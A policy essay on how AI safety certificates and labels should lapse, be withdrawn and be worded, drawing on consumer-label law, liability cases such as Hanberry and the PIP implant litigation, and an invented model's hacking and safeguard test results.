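The design relies on the customer noticing what has changed. A small firm that rents its model from a large developer may not know that the developer has updated it. The terms also contain no explicit duty to report that someone else has published a better scaffold. The duty to report hazards might not cover this, because it concerns hazards to users, and hacking usually harms other people. UL can revise its requirements and set an end date for old certificates, but someone there has to decide to do so.

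### A certificate that lapses when its assumptions fail

Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these conditions changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated tools to monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously.

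This would catch a changed filter within hours, whereas UL's yearly visit might miss it for months. It would need monitoring systems that developers and auditors have not built yet, and much more of the auditor's time. It could also leave buyers without a valid label for long periods. If a developer updates its model every two weeks and a re-test takes ten days, the label is valid for only four days in every fourteen.

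To avoid this, a certifier could run a short test on every update and repeat the full test only after a large change. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger re-certification. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either. If the old version solved 34 of 100 hacking tasks and the new one solves 40, the difference could easily be chance, though a cautious certifier would still print the higher number.

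Automatic monitoring has limits too. It covers only the developer's systems, so it won't detect a scaffold that someone else builds for the same model. And if an assumption that nobody wrote down turns out to be false, that failure won't cause the certificate to lapse.

A fixed end date works better when combined with a list of events that reopen the claim. The list protects readers before that date, and the date protects them if everyone misses a change. Six months seems a sensible maximum for claims about hacking, though this is a judgement, because AISI's trend doesn't measure how fast results improve for a single set of weights. A claim about a company's governance could reasonably last a year.

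### Events that should reopen a label

| Event | What the certifier should do in the first days |
|---|---|
| New weights | Limit the label to the old version. Run the stored tests on the new one with the same scaffold and budget, and begin a full re-test if it does better |
| New permissions or tools | Suspend claims about behaviour and safeguards. Have testers attempt the worst action the new permission allows |
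| A higher score from any credible team | Mark the label "under review" within a day. Obtain the team's scaffold and records, repeat some of its successes, and replace the old figure if they hold up |
| A serious incident | Ask the developer to preserve its records. Find out which version, tools and safeguards were in use, and suspend any claim the incident seems to contradict |
| A fall in the cost of the tested budget | Work out what the same money now buys. If the price has halved, run the hardest tasks again with twice the tokens |

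To be credible, a team needs to give the certifier enough material to repeat its result once, but it doesn't need to be famous. Marking the label "under review" during the check is fairer than leaving it unchanged, which could mislead buyers, or withdrawing it at once, which would let a competitor remove a rival's mark with a false report.

Nobody will announce the last event, so the certifier needs to check prices on a schedule, perhaps every three months. It should also collect the fee for at least one unplanned re-test in advance, because a developer that expects a bad result would otherwise have a reason to delay payment.

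### Taking a label back

When UL withdraws a certificate, the seller must stop referring to it, remove the mark from products and advertising, and destroy or return leftover labels. UL can inspect the seller's premises to check. The terms don't mention telling people who have already bought the product. They also cap UL's liability at the fees the seller paid, so UL risks little under the contract if it is slow to act, though its reputation could suffer.

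The EU has replaced energy labels on a large scale. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) explains that when a product's energy classes change, shops must replace the labels on display within 14 working days. For four months, manufacturers supply both the old label and the new one. In a survey of 207 retailers, 63% found the change easy or very easy. Some manufacturers, however, had trouble with goods already on their way to shops.

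Deciding on the new classes took much longer, four to five years from the start of the review for the labels revised in 2019. An AI certifier could copy the deadline for shops, but it would have to decide on new classes in days.

A withdrawal notice should go directly to every buyer the seller can identify and state the reason. A hospital needs to know whether the certifier found the model giving a wrong dose or the developer just stopped paying for surveillance.

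### Do people look at a live status page?

A label can link to a web page that shows whether it is still valid. This costs little and is worth doing, but most people won't check the page.

UDaily's *To scan or not to scan* describes an experiment in which Kent Messer's team offered oysters to 417 people at a ferry terminal in Delaware. Only 1% of those given a QR code followed it on their own phones, compared with 20% of those given a clickable link and over 50% of those given a scanner. The experiment predates 2020, and people have since had more practice with QR codes. But Giannetti (2025) reported a finding by the consumer group Altroconsumo that in 2025 only 13% of Italians had ever scanned the code on an energy label.

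The database behind those codes lists about two million products and had 6.6 million visits in 2025, or roughly three per product. The European Commission says that neither the public nor public procurement buyers know it well, which is a worse sign for AI labels because procurement buyers have the most reason to check.

*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* tested smart thermostat labels in a survey of 518 people who had bought connected devices. A short explanation of the QR code improved people's understanding of it but had only a modest effect on whether they scanned it. In *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, the Carnegie Mellon University group behind the survey suggests one reason is that people who assume they already know what a label covers see no need to scan.

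AI buyers usually see labels on a screen, so the 20% for a clickable link is probably a better guide than the 1%. But someone who clicks before buying is unlikely to check again every month. If the certifier hosts the label's image, it can change "valid" to "under review" on every website that displays the image, and buyers will see the change without clicking. Copies in printed brochures and screenshots won't update, so the label also needs a visible end date.

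The Carnegie Mellon group also recommends a central registry that software can read. A hospital's purchasing system could then check a label's status every night and alert staff when it changed. This would reach far more of the people who need to know than a page they have to remember to visit.

### Weights that anyone can download

Withdrawal works best while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can fix it or turn it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies or make their owners install an update. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which entered Booz Allen's ranking in seventh place in October, can carry out attacks from a user's own computer without screening by its provider. Withdrawing a label from such a model would warn new users but wouldn't stop people who already had the model from using it.

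The label therefore has to either cover later modification or say that it does not. To cover it, testers should remove the safeguards, train the model further and give it good tools, then state how much money and expert time they used. A label might read, "After $50,000 of further training and 400 hours of expert work, this model did not break into our test network." The label also needs a larger margin for future methods than a label on a hosted model does.

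To exclude modified versions, the label should identify the exact file it covers. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one number in the weights changes. The label can then read, "Applies only to the unmodified file with this code. Further training can remove the safeguards." The label won't cover compressed copies, which many people use because they run on cheaper computers, unless the certifier tests those too.

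A disclaimer that the label covers only the unmodified model is enough for a hospital that wants to know how often the model gets a dose wrong, but not for a claim about hacking or biological weapons, because the people of most concern there will modify the model. If the testers didn't try modifying it, the label should make no reassuring claim about those dangers.

A hospital that downloads a model's weights and keeps its own copy can be sure that the model it uses next year is the one the certifier tested. It often can't be sure of this with a model on someone else's servers, because the developer may change that model without notice. The label on the downloaded model can still go out of date when a new attack appears or the hospital adds a tool.

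## Writing the label: legal limits and a worked example

Whoever drafts the label now has to fit the claim, format and end date into a few words in large type. Most readers will remember only those words, and a regulator or court will start with them if somebody complains that the label was misleading.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It judges the overall impression, so a label can be deceptive even if every sentence on it is true. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, so a developer can't print "resists misuse" on a label before testing the model for it.

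The best official model for an AI safety mark is probably the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012). "Green" is as vague as "safe", and sellers like both words for that reason. The guides apply only to environmental claims, but they explain how the FTC interprets the law on deception, which also covers claims about AI.

In *Certifications and seals of approval*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FTC advises sellers not to use environmental seals that give no reason for the award. People will probably think such a seal means the product is good for the environment in general, which sellers can hardly ever prove. One of the FTC's examples is a globe marked "EarthSmart", awarded to a product for low chemical emissions. The seal is deceptive if the product has no other environmental benefit. It becomes acceptable if it reads "EarthSmart Certified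 for reduced chemical emissions during product usage".

The FTC's *Green Certification Examples* shows an even smaller correction. It prints the same seal twice, once alone and once with the words "Biodegradable", "Recyclable" and "Compostable". The second seal isn't deceptive if those words are accurate.

Several other examples in the guides deal with problems that an AI certifier will face:

- **Industry control.** A "Certified Non-Toxic" seal suggests an independent certifier. It is deceptive if industry members can veto changes to the standard, even when they are a minority on the certifier's board. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could veto the rules of their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a mark from it would have the same problem unless it disclosed their role.
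- **Membership.** A badge showing that a company belongs to an "EcoFriendly" association is deceptive if readers would think the association had evaluated the product. A developer could mislead people in the same way by putting a badge for a voluntary safety pledge beside a model.
- **Fees.** A seller need not disclose that it paid a reasonable fee for certification, because consumers expect this.
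- **Links.** A seal can refer readers to a web page for details, but only if the seal isn't misleading without them.

Under the same section, a seller must have evidence for whatever the seal conveys, even if someone else awarded it. If customers read a mark as "cannot be hacked", the developer can't simply blame the certifier. In 2015, FTC staff sent warning letters to five providers of environmental seals and 32 businesses that displayed them, according to *“Green” Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015).

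### European rules and the CE mark

The European Union has gone further on environmental and social labels. *Directive (EU) 2024/825*, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to every trader that meets its requirements, have a procedure for withdrawing the label, and use an independent body to check compliance.

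The two approaches differ most on seals that a company awards to itself. The FTC would accept such a seal if the seller clearly disclosed that it was self-awarded and limited the claim to specific benefits. The EU directive bans these seals even with the disclosure.

The directive probably doesn't cover a mark about hacking or biological weapons, although a seal for "fair AI" might count as a social label. It also applies only to sales to consumers, as Travalyst's *Vedder ECGT Guidance Document* (2024) explains, so it wouldn't protect a hospital. Older EU rules on misleading advertising do cover AI products sold to consumers. According to CosmeticOBS, French inspectors have used such rules against sellers who overstated what a genuine label meant. Some had made environmental claims based on a label that guaranteed only the absence of substances harmful to health.

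EU law requires the CE mark on certain products. The AI Act requires it only on high-risk systems, so a general-purpose model doesn't get one merely for being a model. The mark is still the provider's own declaration, so it doesn't mean that a public authority approved the AI system or that the system is better than its competitors. If an outside body took part in the assessment, that body's number appears after the mark.

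### When an injured person can sue the certifier

On 30 March 1966, a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes carrying the Good Housekeeping seal. She alleged she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The magazine had said it satisfied itself that advertised products were "good ones". She sued its publisher, Hearst, claiming it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

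In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed Hanberry's claim of negligent misrepresentation to proceed. The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit must take ordinary care in issuing its seal. A seal implies that someone with relevant expertise took reasonable steps to examine the product. The court rejected Hearst's arguments that calling products "good ones" was only an opinion and that its seal promised no more than a replacement or refund.

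The court also held that Hearst could be liable only for carelessness, not automatically for any defect, because it had not claimed to examine every pair. The court never decided whether Hearst had been careless, because the appeal came before any trial. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court called *Hanberry* the only reported California case to hold a publisher liable for a product it had advertised.

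Vague praise offers an AI certifier little protection, because "Trusted AI" would still imply a competent examination. A cap on liability in the certifier's contract with the developer might not help much either, since an injured patient never signed it. The legal rule that the court relied on can cover people who never saw the seal, if the certifier should have expected others to endanger them by relying on the seal. That could include a patient who gets a wrong dose from a certified assistant. The victim of a criminal who used a certified model would have a harder case, because the criminal didn't rely on the label when attacking.

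In Europe, the main cases concern PIP, the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from the certifier TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

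French courts have since been harder on TÜV. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour because its subsidiary had said it checked PIP's raw-material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). A proper check might have revealed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021, an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff (more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants*). In 2023, the highest court quashed this and other appeal judgments in whole or in part and sent the matter to a court in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). TÜV maintains that its job was to verify procedures rather than test implants, and the criminal courts found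 that PIP had defrauded it. But two more rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

A certifier would be safer if it made its checks properly and listed only those it made. A cautious lawyer might prefer to reveal as little as possible about them, but that would leave the public to imagine a fuller examination, which was Hearst's problem. The rulings on warning signs also suggest that a certifier shouldn't ignore a credible report that someone has broken a certified model's safeguards.

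### UL's "AI safety" certificate

UL Solutions tries to control this risk through the contract terms for its AI certificate. It offers "AI safety" certificates of compliance and may let customers mention them in advertising, but the advertising must not imply that UL is "in any way endorsing or certifying the Product" or guaranteeing any aspect of it.

Under this clause, a customer who displays the certificate must not suggest that UL certified the product. That is hard to do when the certificate comes from a famous safety company and has "AI safety" in its name. Lawyers may distinguish between certifying a product and certifying that it meets a list of requirements, but most shoppers won't, and they never see the clause. They will probably conclude that UL tested the AI and found it safe.

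The clause has a legitimate purpose, since it gives UL grounds to stop a customer from advertising "guaranteed safe by UL". But it holds only the customer responsible for misleading wording, when much of the misleading impression comes from UL's own wording. Two other limits in the terms should be stated publicly. UL alone chooses the requirements, and the certificate doesn't extend to a larger product that contains the certified one.

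A better line for a cooling controller that UL assessed only from documents would be "Version 2.1 met UL 3115 for controlling cooling equipment, March 2026. UL reviewed documents and did not test the product." The second sentence would have to change if UL had watched the controller work or reviewed its code, which the terms also allow.

### Moonshot's reduced hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. A typical headline was AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A reader would naturally conclude that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one, and perhaps bad at it.

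The model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model received a program's code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of software such as the Linux kernel with its defences switched on (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The removal reduced the model's score only relative to a version the public never received. That version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Overall, the model still gained almost 48 points over its predecessor. Someone who upgraded from K3 because of the headline would get a much more capable hacking tool.

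Moonshot also published the unflattering figures. Its stated aim, which was narrower than the headlines suggested, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It reported that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so the removal took K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. That is a worthwhile result given Moonshot's aim, but it doesn't support a reassuring label.

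The short version's main fault is that it describes a change but omits the level. An honest line would give the level first: "Solved 81% of hacking tasks, up from 33% for the previous model. Removing hacking material from training prevented a higher score."

Government agencies did better with the older K3, stating what the model can do, to what kind of target, and with how much help. According to TechInformed, they described it as "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

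### Three drafts of one label

Suppose a certifier has to label an invented model, Alder 3, which runs on its developer's servers. Business customers can pay to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on their own examples. The certifier has this record:

- With safeguards on, the first test team made 3,000 different requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. It asked each one once, plainly and in English. Reviewers found no harmful answers.
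- With safeguards off, two teams ran 100 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Together they got the model to solve 52, including eight that take a professional more than a day. With half the tokens, they had solved 47.
- Nobody tested the model after fine-tuning.

The first draft of the label reads **"Certified safe."** The evidence for "certified" is that two teams ran tests, but the word also implies that there was a standard to pass, and many readers will take it to mean government approval. There is no adequate evidence for "safe", and the hacking results count against it. The word would be true only if results were good for every use and every user, since readers could take it to cover anything from medical advice to homework help.

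The second draft of the label is **"No harmful answers in 3,000 trials. Hacking tests by two teams, up to 50 million tokens."** It is misleading even though every word is true.

"No harmful answers in 3,000 trials" is well documented, but it assumes the safeguards stay on and users ask plainly. Readers may think the model lacks dangerous knowledge. "Hacking tests by two teams" is based on both teams' logs and assumes the teams worked separately. It leaves out the result, so most readers will think the model passed. "Up to 50 million tokens" comes from the test settings and assumes readers know how much that is. It makes the testing sound exhaustive, although scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.

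**Draft three:**

> Without safeguards, this model can hack at an expert level. With them, it gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 plain requests. Customised versions were not tested. This label is valid to June 2027.

| Phrase | Evidence | Assumption | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without safeguards, this model can do expert hacking" | It solved 52 of 100 tasks, eight of them longer than a professional's working day | The tasks resemble real hacking, and the model had not seen the answers in training | Any customer can use it for hacking |
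| "With them, it gave no dangerous answers" | No failures in 3,000 trials | Reviewers recognised dangerous answers when they saw them | It never gives dangerous answers |
| "to 3,000 plain requests" | The list of requests, each asked once | Ordinary misuse looks like these requests | The safeguards also stop people who disguise their purpose |
| "Customised versions not tested" | The record contains no test after fine-tuning | Buyers know whether their version has had further training | Customised versions are probably fine, or "customised" only means a new name and logo |
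| "Valid to June 2027" | The certifier's six-month limit | Nothing happens sooner that should reopen the label | The model will be safe until then |

The first sentence describes a success, so better testing can't make it false. It also keeps readers from taking the second sentence as a statement about the model's knowledge. The third is there because the developer sells fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards. If no customer could fine-tune the model, that sentence could move to the panel.

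### The fact panel and the linked record

The panel goes directly below the public line, in the same order on every model's label.

| Alder 3 | Build of 14 November 2026, on the developer's servers |
|---|---|
| Dangerous answers, safeguards on | 0 of 3,000. The true rate for similar requests could be as high as 1 in 1,000 |
| Hacking tasks solved, safeguards off | 52 of 100. More computing would probably raise this |
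| Effort | Two teams for hacking, one for dangerous answers. About $10 of computing per hacking attempt |
| Not tested | Versions with further training, disguised requests, languages other than English |
| Who paid | The developer. The certifier chose the teams |

The "1 in 1,000" comes from the usual calculation for a test without failures, which assumes independent trials and reliable reviewers. Some readers will mistake it for the measured rate, so the actual count comes first on the panel. An earlier version of the hacking row might have read "scores still rising", because the score rose from 47 tasks to 52 when the tokens doubled, but a reader could easily think that the model was teaching itself to hack. "More computing would probably raise this" is harder to misread, though it assumes that the trend continues a little further.

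The 52 is the two teams' combined total, but "Two teams for hacking" could suggest that both teams got the same score. The linked record should therefore give each team's score and the overlap between them. "About $10" assumes current prices, and some readers may mistake it for the cost of a successful attack. The record can give the cost per success, which is higher.

The record should also include the definition of a dangerous answer, the number of errors reviewers missed in a check, how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and the full settings for both sets of trials. If publishing a prompt would help an attacker, the certifier can describe the prompt instead and state that it withheld the wording. The record should include the table of phrases and assumptions so that critics can identify and challenge the weakest assumption.

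Readers should not need the record to correct a false impression left by the public line. To check this, the certifier can run the kind of reader test described earlier with the panel and the link hidden, and see what readers conclude from the line alone. This follows the FTC's rule about web pages. If readers think the safeguards stop a determined attacker, the certifier has to change the line, even if the explanation in the record is clear.

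### Is it too hedged to be useful?

A marketing manager would dislike the third draft because it begins with hacking, contains two negatives and never calls the model safe. A buyer with ten minutes to choose may skip it altogether, and even an accurate label protects nobody if it goes unread. Research on food labels also suggests that simple grades work better than details.

This complaint is partly right, because each extra qualification makes people less likely to read the others. The certifier should delete any that wouldn't change a decision, which is why the public line omits the token budget and the team names. If there is room for only a dozen words, "Can do expert hacking. Safeguards tested on plain requests only, December 2026" keeps most of the useful information. The seller would then have to warn customers about customised versions when they order one.

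But buyers can learn from the remaining qualifications which precautions their own plans require. A hospital that plans to fine-tune Alder 3 needs another test. A security firm that wants the safeguards off should keep the model away from other people's networks. A company planning a public chatbot still needs to test against disguised requests. "Certified safe" is easier to read but less useful, because it would have encouraged all three to skip those precautions.

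A more serious problem is that every leading model might carry nearly the same line. The line would then help people decide how to use a model but not which one to choose. The panel can help them choose if the certifier gives every model the same tests. If a rival gave 12 dangerous answers to the same 3,000 requests, a buyer could see the difference without a grade.

Better wording can't stop a competitor from printing "Certified safe" and winning the sale, but a certifier can keep that claim away from its own mark by making the exact public wording a condition of the licence. Like UL's contract, a contract for Alder 3 would limit what customers can imply. It would also require them to print the exact wording, and let the certifier withdraw the mark if they omitted the first sentence.
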